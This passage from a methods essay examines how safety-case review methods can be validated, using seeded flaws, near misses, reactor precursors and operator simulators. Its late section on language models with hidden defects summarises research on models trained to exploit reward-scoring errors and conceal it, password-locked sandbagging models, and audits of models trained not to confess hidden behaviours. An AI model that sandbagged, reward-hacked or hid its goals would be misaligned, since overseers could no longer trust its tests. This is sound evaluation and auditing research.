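Blinding is hardest for accidents as famous as the Nimrod fire, which engineers can recognise from the technical details alone. Engineers usually know about such accidents from retellings. *I knew it all along*, a dissertation on how hindsight bias spreads, found that written accounts reflect their authors' hindsight bias and can increase their readers' bias. An engineer who has read a dramatic account of the fire may therefore remember the warnings as clearer than they were. Researchers could exclude reviewers who recognise the system, but this would remove many of those with the most relevant expertise.

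Language models raise the same difficulty when they act as reviewers. Training data drawn from much of the public internet probably includes the inquiry report, along with news stories, lectures and engineering articles about the accident. If a model flags the fatal hazard, it may be repeating the inquiry's conclusion instead of analysing the argument. Removing the aircraft's name may not prevent this, because the remaining technical details can be enough to link the safety case to the report. Asking the model whether it recognises the system also gives only weak evidence, because the report could influence its verdict even if the model doesn't identify the source.

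One check is to edit the safety case to remove the fatal problem, for example by adding proper insulation for the hot duct and an analysis of leaks. A model that still raises the old objection is probably relying on what it learned from the inquiry. A cleaner solution is to use a model whose training data end before the accident, which for the crash of UPS Flight 2976 means before 4 November 2025. Such a model could have learned about the earlier bearing fractures if they were public, but not that an engine would come off. But researchers would be testing an old model, and they would have to wait for new accidents to test its successors in the same way.

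## Can deliberately planted flaws show whether a review method works?

Researchers can test a review method without waiting for accidents by planting flaws in a safety argument that appears sound and seeing whether reviewers notice them. Engineers call these seeded flaws. The researchers know where each flaw is, so nobody has to work out afterwards which part of the argument failed. No accident has happened that could distort the reviewers' judgement. Researchers can also plant as many flaws as they need.

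### Setting up the experiment

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether reviewers of infusion pumps do better with a checklist or with an open search for defeaters. An experiment could go like this:

1. **Collect sound arguments.** Experienced engineers go through 30 safety cases and repair every serious flaw they can find.
2. **Plant the flaws.** In a copy of each case, the researchers damage one step of the reasoning, and they record the type and severity of the flaw in advance. In one copy, the air-bubble tests used an older sensor than the one on sale, which is serious. In another, a test report has the wrong date, which is minor.
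3. **Keep the clean copies.** Each damaged case then has a twin that differs only in the planted flaw.
4. **Assign reviewers to methods at random.** Otherwise the more skilful reviewers might all choose the same method. Each reviewer sees only one copy of each case and does not know whether it is the damaged one.
5. **Score the objections.** An objection to the damaged step is a hit. An objection to the same step in the clean copy is a false alarm. The scorers do not know which method the reviewer used.

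Reviewers will also object to steps where no flaw was planted, and sometimes they will be right. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026), a language model checked small diagrams of arguments and produced 261 objections. 218 of the objections concerned labels that the researchers had filled in mechanically, and most of those 218 were correct. Somebody therefore has to examine unexpected objections before counting them as the reviewer's mistakes.

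### Hits, false alarms and d′

The hit rate is the share of flawed items that reviewers flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that they wrongly flag. As in the study of past accidents, a high hit rate means little by itself, so psychologists combine the two rates into a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50 per cent becomes 0, 80 per cent becomes 0.84 and 30 per cent becomes −0.52. These are invented results for three methods:

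| Method | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 80% | 30% | 0.84 + 0.52 ≈ 1.37 |
| **B** | 80% | 60% | 0.84 − 0.25 ≈ 0.59 |
| **C** | 60% | 10% | 0.25 + 1.28 ≈ 1.53 |

Methods A and B find the same number of flaws, but A is much better at telling flawed steps from sound ones. Method C finds the fewest flaws but is the best of the three at this, with the highest d′.

The measure assumes that each step in an argument raises some level of suspicion in the reviewer, higher on average for flawed steps, and that the reviewer objects when the suspicion passes a threshold. If suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of step, d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. A reviewer who objects more readily has a lower threshold, and so objects to more flawed steps and more sound ones, but d′ stays the same. With a low enough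 threshold, for example, reviewers using method A could catch 95 per cent of the flaws, but they would also object to about 61 per cent of the sound steps.

A regulator should not choose a method by d′ alone. Missing a fatal flaw may be far worse than investigating a false alarm, which would favour A over C. The base rate of flaws also matters. If 50 steps in every 1,000 have serious flaws, method A flags 40 of them along with 285 sound steps, so only about one in eight of its objections is right.

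### Estimating how many flaws remain

Planted flaws can also help to estimate how many real ones a document contains. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed this for software in the early 1970s. Suppose an engineer plants 20 errors in a program, and testers find 15 of them along with 30 native errors, meaning errors that were already there. The testers found 75 per cent of the planted errors. If they found the same share of the native ones, then

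native errors = 30 / 0.75 = 40,

and ten are still in the program. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some and seeing what share of a later catch has marks.

Chance alone makes the estimate fairly uncertain. Finding 15 of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 51 to 91 per cent, which puts the number of native errors between about 33 and 59. The larger problem is the assumption that planted and native errors are equally easy to find. If native errors are half as easy to find, there are 80 of them, and 50 remain unfound instead of ten.

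### Planted errors in manuscripts and software

Medical journals have tested their reviewers with planted errors several times. In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) wrote a manuscript about a fictitious migraine drug trial, planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it, and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. About 200 replied. Those who recommended rejection had found 39 per cent of the major errors on average, compared with 30 per cent for those who recommended revision and 17 per cent for the 15 who recommended acceptance. Two-thirds of all the reviewers failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

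Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) used planted errors to compare review procedures in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, which is closer to what a safety regulator would need. They put eight weaknesses into a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had accepted, then randomly varied whether reviewers knew who wrote the paper and whether they signed their reviews. The 221 reviewers who responded found two weaknesses on average, and neither procedure made a significant difference. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) tested training in *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* About 600 reviewers read up to three papers with nine major errors each and found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine on average. Training had only a small effect.

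Before these experiments, an editor could have believed that reviewers caught most serious errors, because nobody had counted the ones they missed. But the experimenters gave reviewers no copies without planted errors, so they could not calculate false-alarm rates or d′, or tell whether a reviewer who found many errors was perceptive or just complained about everything.

Software researchers have checked whether artificial faults behave like real ones. They often create the artificial faults automatically by making small changes to a program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, found that tests detected automatically created faults about as easily as real ones in a program whose real faults were known. Faults planted by hand were harder to detect than real ones. Just,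 Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied 357 real faults from five programs. Sets of tests that caught more artificial faults also tended to catch more real ones. For 73 per cent of the real faults, the tests that exposed them also exposed artificial faults that other tests had missed.

These results are encouraging for software testing, but they depended on comparisons with large collections of real faults, and nobody has a similar collection for safety arguments. The results also show that hand-planted faults can be harder to find than real ones, so a seeded test does not always overstate reviewers' ability.

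### What exists for safety arguments

There seems to be no published experiment in which people or language models reviewed safety arguments with planted flaws and clean copies for comparison.

The nearest proposal comes from Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, a survey of 20 papers on translating safety and similar arguments into formal logic. None of them offered substantial evidence that this helps. A computer can check a translated argument for formal fallacies, which are errors of structure, but it cannot detect errors that depend on what the words mean. In Graydon's example, banks are next to rivers, Desert Bank is a bank, and a program therefore "proves" that Desert Bank is next to a river. Graydon suggested five experiments:

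- One group of volunteers looks only for informal fallacies, such as the one about the bank, and another looks for both kinds. The experimenters compare the time taken and count the formal fallacies that people miss.
- Volunteers translate arguments into logic while the experimenters time them.
- Readers from different professions get formal or ordinary versions, and the experimenters measure speed and comprehension.
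- People fill in argument templates with and without an automatic checker, and the experimenters count the errors.
- Volunteers judge whether evidence is sufficient, and the experimenters measure the time taken and how closely the judgements agree.

To count missed fallacies, the experimenters would have to know how many the arguments contained. Graydon does not say how they would know this, but planting the fallacies would be the simplest way. Real arguments may contain few formal fallacies. Graydon reports that an earlier review of three safety arguments found 45 fallacies, none of them strictly formal. Each of the two reviewers missed some that the other flagged.

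Habli and colleagues propose a broader research programme in which researchers would spell out, step by step, rival theories of how safety cases affect safety, and then find out which theory best fits the evidence. They prefer experiments but expect observational case studies to be more feasible. They do not suggest planting flaws, but an experiment that did so could test one step in such a theory, such as the claim that a written argument helps reviewers notice missing evidence.

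Some experiments on assurance arguments have measured things other than the detection of planted flaws. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, tested whether the notation people use influences the structure of their arguments. Yamamoto, Morisaki and Atsumi (2017), in *A Practical Approach to develop assurance case*, compared two ways of reviewing 14 students' cases for the heating control of an electric kettle. Two reviewers first read each case directly and then redrew it as a diagram of things and the relations between them. They made 9.8 findings per case with the diagrams and 3.1 with direct reading.

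Double counting accounts for part of this apparent threefold improvement, because an isolated item in a diagram was scored as both unnecessary and untraceable. Without the duplicates, the ratio falls to about 2.4. The reviewers had also read each case once before drawing the diagram. Most importantly, nobody knew how many flaws the cases contained, so the extra findings could have been real flaws, false alarms or a mixture. Planted flaws and clean copies would have helped to tell them apart.

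Research on language models has the same gap. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) found 14 works on the subject, eight of which tested how well the models performed. In those eight, researchers quizzed models about notation, compared their output with what people had written, or compared models and prompts with one another. Graydon and Lehman concluded that none of these studies had shown the models to be effective, partly because the models might have seen the published examples in training. Later work such as *LLMs as Judges* also uses existing assurance cases.

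### Experiments on related documents

In 2026, researchers planted flaws in several kinds of document that resemble safety arguments. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* tested a language model on argument diagrams. The model found nearly all the defects, but it also wrongly flagged 11 of 112 correct diagrams. It gave inconsistent verdicts on 6.2 per cent of the correct diagrams when asked the same question three times. It wrongly flagged 13.8 per cent of the correct diagrams that included an exception, a premise that blocks an argument much as a defeater does, compared with 5.6 per cent of those without one. It sometimes treated the exception as support for the argument. The diagrams had only three to ten elements, whereas an industrial assurance case for a car's cruise control has 317 and one for CERN's Large Hadron Collider has 506.

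Language models did less well on research claims. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) gave the same evidence to a fixed checking program and two language-model judges, one with a calculator and one without. The program detected all 553 planted faults, while the judge without a calculator detected 61.8 per cent and the judge with one detected 57.7 per cent. None of the three raised a false alarm on 19 clean controls, but by the rule of three, that is too few controls to rule out a false-alarm rate of about 15 per cent.

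Planting many flaws can also make a test seem to provide more evidence than it does. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes a test of AI code review in which some differences between methods at first seemed statistically significant, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.019. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the methods are equally good.) But several defects were in the same piece of code, and a reviewer who understands that code well may find all of them. When the analysis allowed for this, the p-values rose to 0.0625 and 0.109, above the usual limit of 0.05. The gain from a second look came entirely from one case.

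A standard formula shows how much information such clustering costs. If each case contains *m* flaws and the results within a case have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* flaws are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With five flaws in each of 20 safety cases and a correlation of 0.3, the 100 flaws are worth about 45. Using more safety cases would therefore help more than planting extra flaws in the same ones.

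### Planting omissions

Planted flaws tend to be local and visible, such as a wrong number or a conclusion that does not follow, but the most dangerous flaws in real safety arguments are often omissions. The Nimrod's safety case, for example, lacked an analysis of the fleet's fuel leaks. Only five of the 45 fallacies found in the three safety arguments were omissions of key evidence, but that may be because omissions are hard to spot.

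Researchers can plant omissions too. For *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026), an AI agent put nine defects into each of 47 software design documents. Three were missing decisions that the document should have recorded, three were conflicts with requirements that appeared only in a separate conversation, and three were visible in the document. Reviewers who have not seen the conversation should rarely find the conflicts with it, so a low detection rate for those defects among these reviewers helps confirm that the planting worked.

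A safety experiment could separate omissions in the same way. Reviewers can use general knowledge to notice some omissions, such as the lack of any mention of battery failure. They can find others only by requesting another document, so the researchers would need to provide an archive of test reports and maintenance records. This would make the experiment more realistic but much more expensive.

Some review methods are designed to expose omissions. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues propose software that would flag an argument that infers a system is safe because each part is safe, without mentioning how the parts interact. Yamamoto and colleagues had an undergraduate work out from a specification what a piece of security software should contain and then look for the matching code. The student found code for all but one item,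 and the missing code corresponded to a real vulnerability. One known flaw makes for a very small test. Researchers could repeat it with many flaws, but they could not plant a kind of omission that nobody has thought of yet.

### Taking flaws from real cases

Researchers who invent flaws may choose ones that suit their preferred method. Official inquiries are a better source, because they describe flaws that got past real reviewers. For example, a researcher could move the bearing problem from UPS Flight 2976 to an invented industrial crane, whose maker extends the inspection interval without considering fractures already reported in service. Engineers and language models would find the accident harder to recognise in the new setting.

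Reviews of safety cases can find real flaws without an accident to expose them. An outside team checked every element of the argument in Google DeepMind's scheming safety case, with two members reviewing separate branches and then criticising each other's work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the team found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms and unresolved defeaters, among other problems. Researchers could use such a case as the flawed copy and repair it to make the clean one, so they would not have to invent flaws.

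Classifications of flaws help researchers plant a wider range of them. Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and Pease (2006) based theirs partly on fallacies in real safety arguments. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, added problems with evidence and operating conditions, and arrived at seven broad categories. One of their examples is the inference that a drone's battery will last an eight-minute flight because it lasted for two one-minute flights. In another, the tests used to set a maximum wind speed left out turbulent wind. Planting equal numbers of flaws from each category would show which kinds a method tends to miss. But the taxonomy draws on only six safety arguments, and its categories overlap, so the hit rate for a category could depend on how the researchers classified borderline flaws.

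*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard form for recording a defeater, with fields for the claim it affects, its source and its severity. One card concerns a drone that has to detect and avoid other aircraft. The safety argument assumes that using several sensors makes detection more reliable, but combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify the errors they share. To turn this into a test, researchers could include convincing evidence of calibration in the clean copy of the argument and remove it from the flawed copy. Many published defeaters are too vague for this, amounting to little more than "Unless it doesn't work". The public collection has 12 further cards from seven systems, which is a useful start but too few for a large experiment.

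The severity of a flaw is harder to establish. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analyses data in which two experts rated the reasons given for 75 defeaters. They agreed on 42, no more often than chance would predict. They were rating quality rather than severity, but researchers should probably not rely on one expert's label for either. There is more objective evidence that a flaw is serious if it caused an accident. All these sources share a bias, though, because they contain only flaws that somebody eventually found.

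### Reviewers who expect flaws

People who know they are in an experiment on finding errors will probably read more suspiciously than usual. They will also meet flaws more often than they do at work, and people are worse at finding rare things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

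Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 X-rays of breasts with cancer and 50 without into radiologists' ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of these cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a test where half showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent. Reading a long safety argument is very different from scanning an image, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, reviewers may catch a smaller share of flaws in ordinary work than in an experiment where half the arguments are flawed.

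A regulator could copy the radiology experiment and hide a few safety cases with planted flaws in reviewers' ordinary workload. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Reviewers could agree in advance to occasional tests without knowing when they would come. The regulator would have to record every planted flaw and ensure that no decision about a real product relied on an altered document.

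Making planted flaws as rare as real ones greatly increases the number of reviews needed. If only one case in 20 is flawed, reviewers would have to complete about 5,800 reviews for each method to cover the 290 flawed cases needed to tell an 80 per cent hit rate from a 70 per cent one. Running the main comparison with many flaws, and then a smaller one with few to check whether the better method is still better, would take fewer reviews. In visual search, rarity mostly makes people raise their threshold for reporting something and has less effect on d′, so the results of a comparison based on d′ may apply better to rare flaws than those of one based on hits.

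### From finding flaws to judging the argument

A reviewer can be good at finding flaws but bad at judging how they affect the top claim, much as Einhorn's pathologists noticed useful features of a disease but combined them badly. *From Prose to Properties* reports a similar result for two language-model judges, one of which had a calculator. On the 447 sets of evidence that both completed, the judge with the calculator found slightly more planted faults (318 of 484, compared with 307) but reached fewer correct overall verdicts (383, compared with 415). Ranking the judges only by faults found would therefore put them in the wrong order for a regulator who needs a verdict.

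Experimenters can also test verdicts by asking reviewers to rate the whole argument. Nobody knows exactly how strong the clean copy is, but it should be stronger than the damaged one. Researchers could prepare three versions of a pump's safety case: a clean one, one with a minor gap in the nurses' trial, and one that also relies on tests of the wrong bubble sensor. A good method should rate them in that order, from strongest to weakest. This test works for numerical methods too, as long as the analysts who enter the values do not know which version they have.

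Such a test can expose a method that ignores serious flaws, but it is much less useful for checking how far a rating should fall. If one formula lowers the confidence rating from 0.95 to 0.90 because of the wrong sensor and another lowers it to 0.30, both have ranked the versions correctly. The larger drop seems more sensible, but the experiment provides no correct number to compare it with. When the flaws are in different arguments, the correct ranking is also uncertain. Engineers could reasonably disagree about whether a pump with an untested bubble sensor has a weaker case than one whose maker never considered battery failure, and the researchers who planted both flaws would not know either.

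## Can near misses, simulators or deliberately defective systems supply outcomes?

Spotting a flaw planted in a document shows that a reviewer read the argument well, but it doesn't show whether a real system worked or failed. Researchers can get real outcomes without waiting for a catastrophe by counting failures that stopped short of disaster, putting operators through emergencies in a simulator, or building a system with a hidden defect so that they know a claim about its safety is false.

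### Reactors that came close

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in 1979. Precursors are events at American reactors that could have led to severe core damage if other things had also gone wrong. For initiating events, such as losing power from the grid, NRC staff calculate the probability that core damage would follow. For degraded conditions, such as a backup generator being out of order for three months, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over that period. The usual threshold for a precursor is one in a million.

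Plant operators filed 165 event reports in 2024, according to the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). Staff screened out 141 and examined the other 24. Nine of those were precursors, and staff found a tenth that no operator had reported. There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period of the programme.

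Even 74 precursors would be useful for checking an assessment method. Suppose somebody had rated the safety argument for every American reactor in 2014, judging half of the arguments strong and half weak, and the reactors with weak arguments had gone on to have twice as many precursors as the others. About 49 of the 74 would then have happened at the reactors with weak arguments, and a study would have had roughly an 83 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The study could not have used meltdowns instead, because there were none.

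That calculation treats the precursors as independent, and many are not. One generator fault at the Susquehanna plant counted as two precursors, one for each reactor. Three of the ten precursors in 2024 happened at the South Texas plant, where only one had occurred earlier in the programme's history.

Two of the 74 precursors, both losses of grid power, account for about 65 per cent of the total calculated risk. If researchers count every precursor equally, minor events dominate the result, but if they weight precursors by risk, it depends mostly on those two.

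Staff calculate the weights by mapping the observed failures onto accident sequences in a risk model, as NRC (1999) describes. If the model omits some way for a core to melt, an event that nearly caused that kind of meltdown could get a low weight. The weights are therefore a poor check on the risk model, or on an argument that relies on it.

The failures are better evidence than the scores, because a generator either starts or it doesn't. The programme also counts failures whether or not anyone was at fault. NRC staff could not directly attribute a generator failure at the Sequoyah plant in 2023 to the operator's poor maintenance instructions, but they still recorded a precursor for each of the two reactors. Counting failures this way leaves less room for hindsight than asking whether somebody should have prevented them.

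### Do small failures have the same causes as large ones?

Precursors are a good substitute for catastrophes only if similar weaknesses cause both. In 1931 H. W. Heinrich claimed that major injuries, minor injuries and accidents without injury all had the same causes. He also proposed that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Safety managers still draw these proportions as a triangle.

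A stable ratio of near misses to accidents would not show that they had the same causes. Flat batteries in infusion pumps might outnumber fatal overdoses by 300 to one, but better batteries would not prevent a nurse from typing the wrong dose.

Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, tested the claim about causes directly on 240 incidents at one British railway company. The incidents included near misses, cases of damage, and cases of death or injury. Using a list of 21 possible causes, she assigned 750 causes in total, about three per incident. Only three causes differed significantly in frequency between the levels of severity: training, procedures, and errors from lack of knowledge. Wright called this qualified support for common causes.

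The support is fairly weak, because a study of this size could easily overlook real differences. Suppose each level of severity had 80 incidents, and some cause contributed to 20 per cent of near misses but 35 per cent of injuries. A comparison of those two groups would miss the difference about four times in ten. Broad categories also hide differences, since "procedures" could cover both a missing signature and an instruction to drive through a red signal.

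Yorio and Moore, in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, used records from more than 25,000 American mines for 2000 to 2012. Mines with more nonfatal incidents in one year were more likely to have a death in the next. The more severe of these incidents predicted deaths more strongly, although this pattern depended on how the researchers grouped incidents by severity. The studies they review disagree about whether minor and severe incidents have the same causes.

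Minor injuries at a mine can predict deaths there even when the two have different causes, because a badly run mine may have more of both. That would be enough for an inspector deciding which mine to visit, but not for checking a judgement about a particular safety argument, which may be strong on roof falls but very weak on explosions.

Near misses are more convincing if they follow the same sequence of events as the feared accident until something stops it. The bearing fractures on MD-11 aircraft before the crash of UPS Flight 2976 were near misses of this kind, though they could settle only one of the two claims in that argument.

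### Near misses that nobody reports

Unlike crashes, many near misses leave no physical evidence, so they are known only if someone involved reports them, and that person may prefer not to. Wright relied partly on train drivers' voluntary, confidential reports. People may also fail to see a near miss as a failure, as in the experiment with students and NASA staff.

Reporting habits can hide a real difference between good and bad safety arguments. Suppose companies with strong arguments have 100 near misses and report 80 per cent of them, while companies with weak arguments have 200 and report 40 per cent. Both groups file 80 reports, so a method that correctly distinguished strong arguments from weak ones would look useless. If the companies with weak arguments reported only 20 per cent, they would file 40 reports, and the method would appear to rate the worse arguments higher.

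Independent inspection helps. Eight of the ten nuclear precursors in 2024 resulted from inspection findings, including the only one without an operator's report. But inspectors may look harder at plants they already distrust. If the same distrust affected their view of the safety argument, their findings would agree with that view because of the distrust rather than the quality of the argument.

### Measurements tied to claims

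When equipment records its own failures, the data depend less on people's willingness to report. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires makers to use safety performance indicators. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and belongs to a particular claim in the safety case.

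The safety case for the camera system that has to spot traffic cones might claim that the system finds at least 95 per cent of cones in all weather. The maker could compare the cones that its cars detect each month with a map of roadworks. If the share drops to 93 per cent, the claim is false. But a monthly share above 95 per cent does not show that the claim is true, because the system could still miss half of the cones in heavy rain.

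Lagging indicators measure harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators, such as how often an emergency braking system activates unexpectedly, give earlier warning. UL 4600 does not allow makers to rely on lagging indicators alone.

Indicators could supply many more outcomes for validation than accidents do. Before the cars went on the road, reviewers would estimate the probability that each claim would survive two years of measurements. If they gave 50 claims a 90 per cent chance each, about five should fail. If the estimates were right and the claims failed independently, the chance of 15 or more failures would be less than 1 in 10,000, so 15 failures would almost certainly mean the reviewers had been overconfident. Researchers could give the same claims to reviewers using another method and see whose estimates were closer to the results. Nobody seems to have published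 such a comparison.

The maker's choices would affect the result, because a lenient threshold makes a claim look true and the reviewers who trusted it look right. Ratiu and colleagues also point out that a large safety case has too many claims for each to have an indicator. The claims that are easiest to measure may also be the easiest to judge.

Above all, indicators mostly test the claims rather than the reasoning that connects them. Every sub-claim about an infusion pump could be consistent with years of measurements even if the safety case omitted the pump's battery. To detect such gaps, Ratiu and colleagues propose also monitoring for losses that occur when no lower-level indicator has crossed its threshold. This would reveal the missing hazard only after it had caused some harm.

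### Control-room crews in a simulator

A simulator can produce a rare emergency safely and on demand. Nuclear engineers have used simulators to test human reliability analysis (HRA), a family of methods that estimate how likely operators are to fail at a task. These estimates go into the probabilistic risk assessments that many nuclear safety arguments rely on. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* describes the first major comparison of HRA predictions with the performance of real crews in simulated nuclear accidents.

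Fourteen crews of licensed operators faced two simulated emergencies at a research simulator in Halden, Norway. One was a burst tube in a steam generator and the other was a loss of the water supply to the steam generators, each in a simple and a complex version. In the complex version of the burst tube emergency, the radiation indicators that normally help reveal the burst had failed. Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions, covering 15 ways a crew might fail.

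The organisers took care to avoid the biases that affect reviews of past accidents. Crews did not know which emergencies were coming. The staff who analysed the crews' performance had not seen the predictions, and the group that evaluated the predictions did not see the crews' results until afterwards.

The analysts did worst on the hardest tasks, which many of them thought much easier than they were. One team put the chance of failure at 2.5 per cent for a task at which every crew failed. Predictions for the same task also varied widely. Those for the burst tube typically differed by a factor of about 100, even after the organisers set aside the highest and lowest. No method was consistently the most accurate, and none consistently overestimated the chance of failure, although regulators often assume that some methods do and use them as a cautious first check.

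Some teams correctly identified what would make a task difficult for the crew but hardly changed their estimates of the probability of failure, so even a detailed description of how a crew might fail did not guarantee a realistic probability. Einhorn's pathologists had the same trouble.

In the simulator, every crew that failed to start emergency cooling before the steam generators ran dry still started it before the core would have been damaged. The changing situation had given them new information. Most teams had wrongly assumed that a crew that missed the first deadline would probably fail at the next opportunity too.

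With so few crews, the results are much less informative about easy tasks. If none of 14 crews fails, the organisers' 90 per cent interval for the failure probability runs from 1 in 10,000 to 13 per cent. The organisers therefore relied heavily on a ranking of the tasks by difficulty, based on recordings, interviews and observed problems as well as failures. This made better use of the data, but it also made the criterion depend partly on expert judgement again.

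Another problem was that, with one exception, only one team used each method, so a good result could have come from the method or from the analysts. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) reports a follow-up with four crews at an American plant's training simulator and nine teams of analysts. At least two teams used each of the main methods. For most tasks, estimates from teams using the same method differed by a factor of about ten or less. Much of that variation came from decisions the methods left to the analysts, such as which factors to consider and how heavily to weight them. For the same reason, a trial of methods for judging safety arguments would need several assessors for each method.

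These experiments tested one part of a nuclear safety argument, the probability that a control-room crew fails at a given task. An accurate figure does not show that the risk assessment includes every serious accident sequence, or that the plant is acceptably safe. The Halden study also covered only certain emergencies at reactors running at full power. Operators in a simulator may be more alert than a crew on an uneventful night shift.

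Other parts of an argument could go through a similar test. Reviewers might read the evidence that nurses can program an infusion pump without dosing errors, then predict how many of 100 new nurses will make an error on a simulated ward. Comparing their predictions with the results would check their judgement of that claim within weeks.

### Language models with hidden defects

Engineers could also build a pump with a sensor that misses air bubbles and see whether anyone finds the defect. AI researchers have run similar tests on language models trained to misbehave in a chosen way.

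In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. Four teams and one model are too few to show how often auditors would succeed.

Marks and colleagues did not include sound models, so their experiment could not show how often auditors would mistake a sound model for a defective one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include them. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models. Two did much worse on some tests unless the question contained a password. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double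 negatives.

A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers without training the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three sound models. Tossing a coin would have classified 2.5 correctly on average. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team got two right. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the sound models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model was a sandbagger. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that one team and so few models cannot give reliable error rates.

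Sheshadri and colleagues made the test much larger by replacing human auditors with an AI agent. They trained 56 models across 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or praising only the work of researchers at one company. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58 per cent with the best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue.

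Useful evidence did not always lead to the right conclusion. One model became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. A tool gave the agent summaries that described this directly, but the agent mistook the growing enthusiasm for flattery.

How the researchers had implanted a behaviour also affected which tools worked. They used documents describing the behaviour for some models and examples of it for others, then trained the models in one of two ways not to confess. On the hardest combination, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than conversation alone, and none did much better. A ranking of audit methods based on one kind of implanted defect may therefore be wrong for another, and for defects that arise by accident. Because all 56 models had a hidden behaviour, the experiment could not produce a false-alarm rate.

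### Two safety cases for twin systems

The auditors in these experiments examined a model, not an argument about it. Researchers can weaken a safety argument by planting a flaw in its text, but the system it describes may still be safe. If they implant a defect in the system instead, the safety claim is false, though the argument for it may still look strong. To test reviewers of arguments, researchers would need a safety case for the defective system and another for an otherwise identical system without the defect.

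For example, researchers could train one model to hide a dangerous skill and use another that lacks it. Two teams of equal ability would each test one model and write a safety case claiming that it lacks the skill, without knowing which model they had. Reviewers would then rate both safety cases without access to the models. A team that discovered the skill could not honestly make the claim, so reviewers would see only the defects that the writers had missed, which is roughly what happens in real reviews.

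About 47 independent pairs would be enough to distinguish a method that rates the sound model higher 70 per cent of the time from one that does no better than chance. This is far fewer than the 21,200 systems a study of catastrophes would need, but each pair would need its own defect, and AuditBench has only 14 behaviours.

The comparison could still penalise good reviewers. If both safety cases rely only on low scores in tests of the dangerous skill, a careful reviewer should reject both, because a model that hides the skill also gets low scores. The study would then record a false alarm for the sound model, even though the reviewer judged its argument correctly. Researchers could reduce this problem by having the writers prepare two versions of each safety case, one with tests designed to expose hidden skills and one without. A good method should give low ratings to both models' cases when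 those tests are missing.

The sound twin would also be an imperfect standard, because researchers would know that it lacked the implanted defect but not that it was safe in every other respect. This would matter less for a narrow top claim about one skill than for a claim that the model is acceptably safe.

The most informative cases would be those where everyone considered the writers' tests thorough and the defective model still passed them. A reviewer who approved one such case might have made no mistake, but if reviewers gave many such claims a 95 per cent chance of being true and half were false, they would be placing too much trust in the tests. Flaws planted in a text could not reveal this, because experimenters can plant only the weaknesses they already know about.

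## Does agreement between assessors show that they are right?

Agreement between reviewers is the easiest evidence to collect about a review method. Researchers need only a second reviewer, whereas testing the method against accidents, planted flaws or defective systems requires evidence from outside the reviews. For example, they can give two engineers the same safety case for an infusion pump, keep them apart until both have finished, and compare the verdicts. This takes days instead of years, works for any kind of system and involves no hindsight.

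Agreement between assessors measures reliability. If the two engineers contradict each other about whether the bubble tests support the alarm claim, at least one of them is wrong, but they could also agree and both be wrong.

### Agreement by chance

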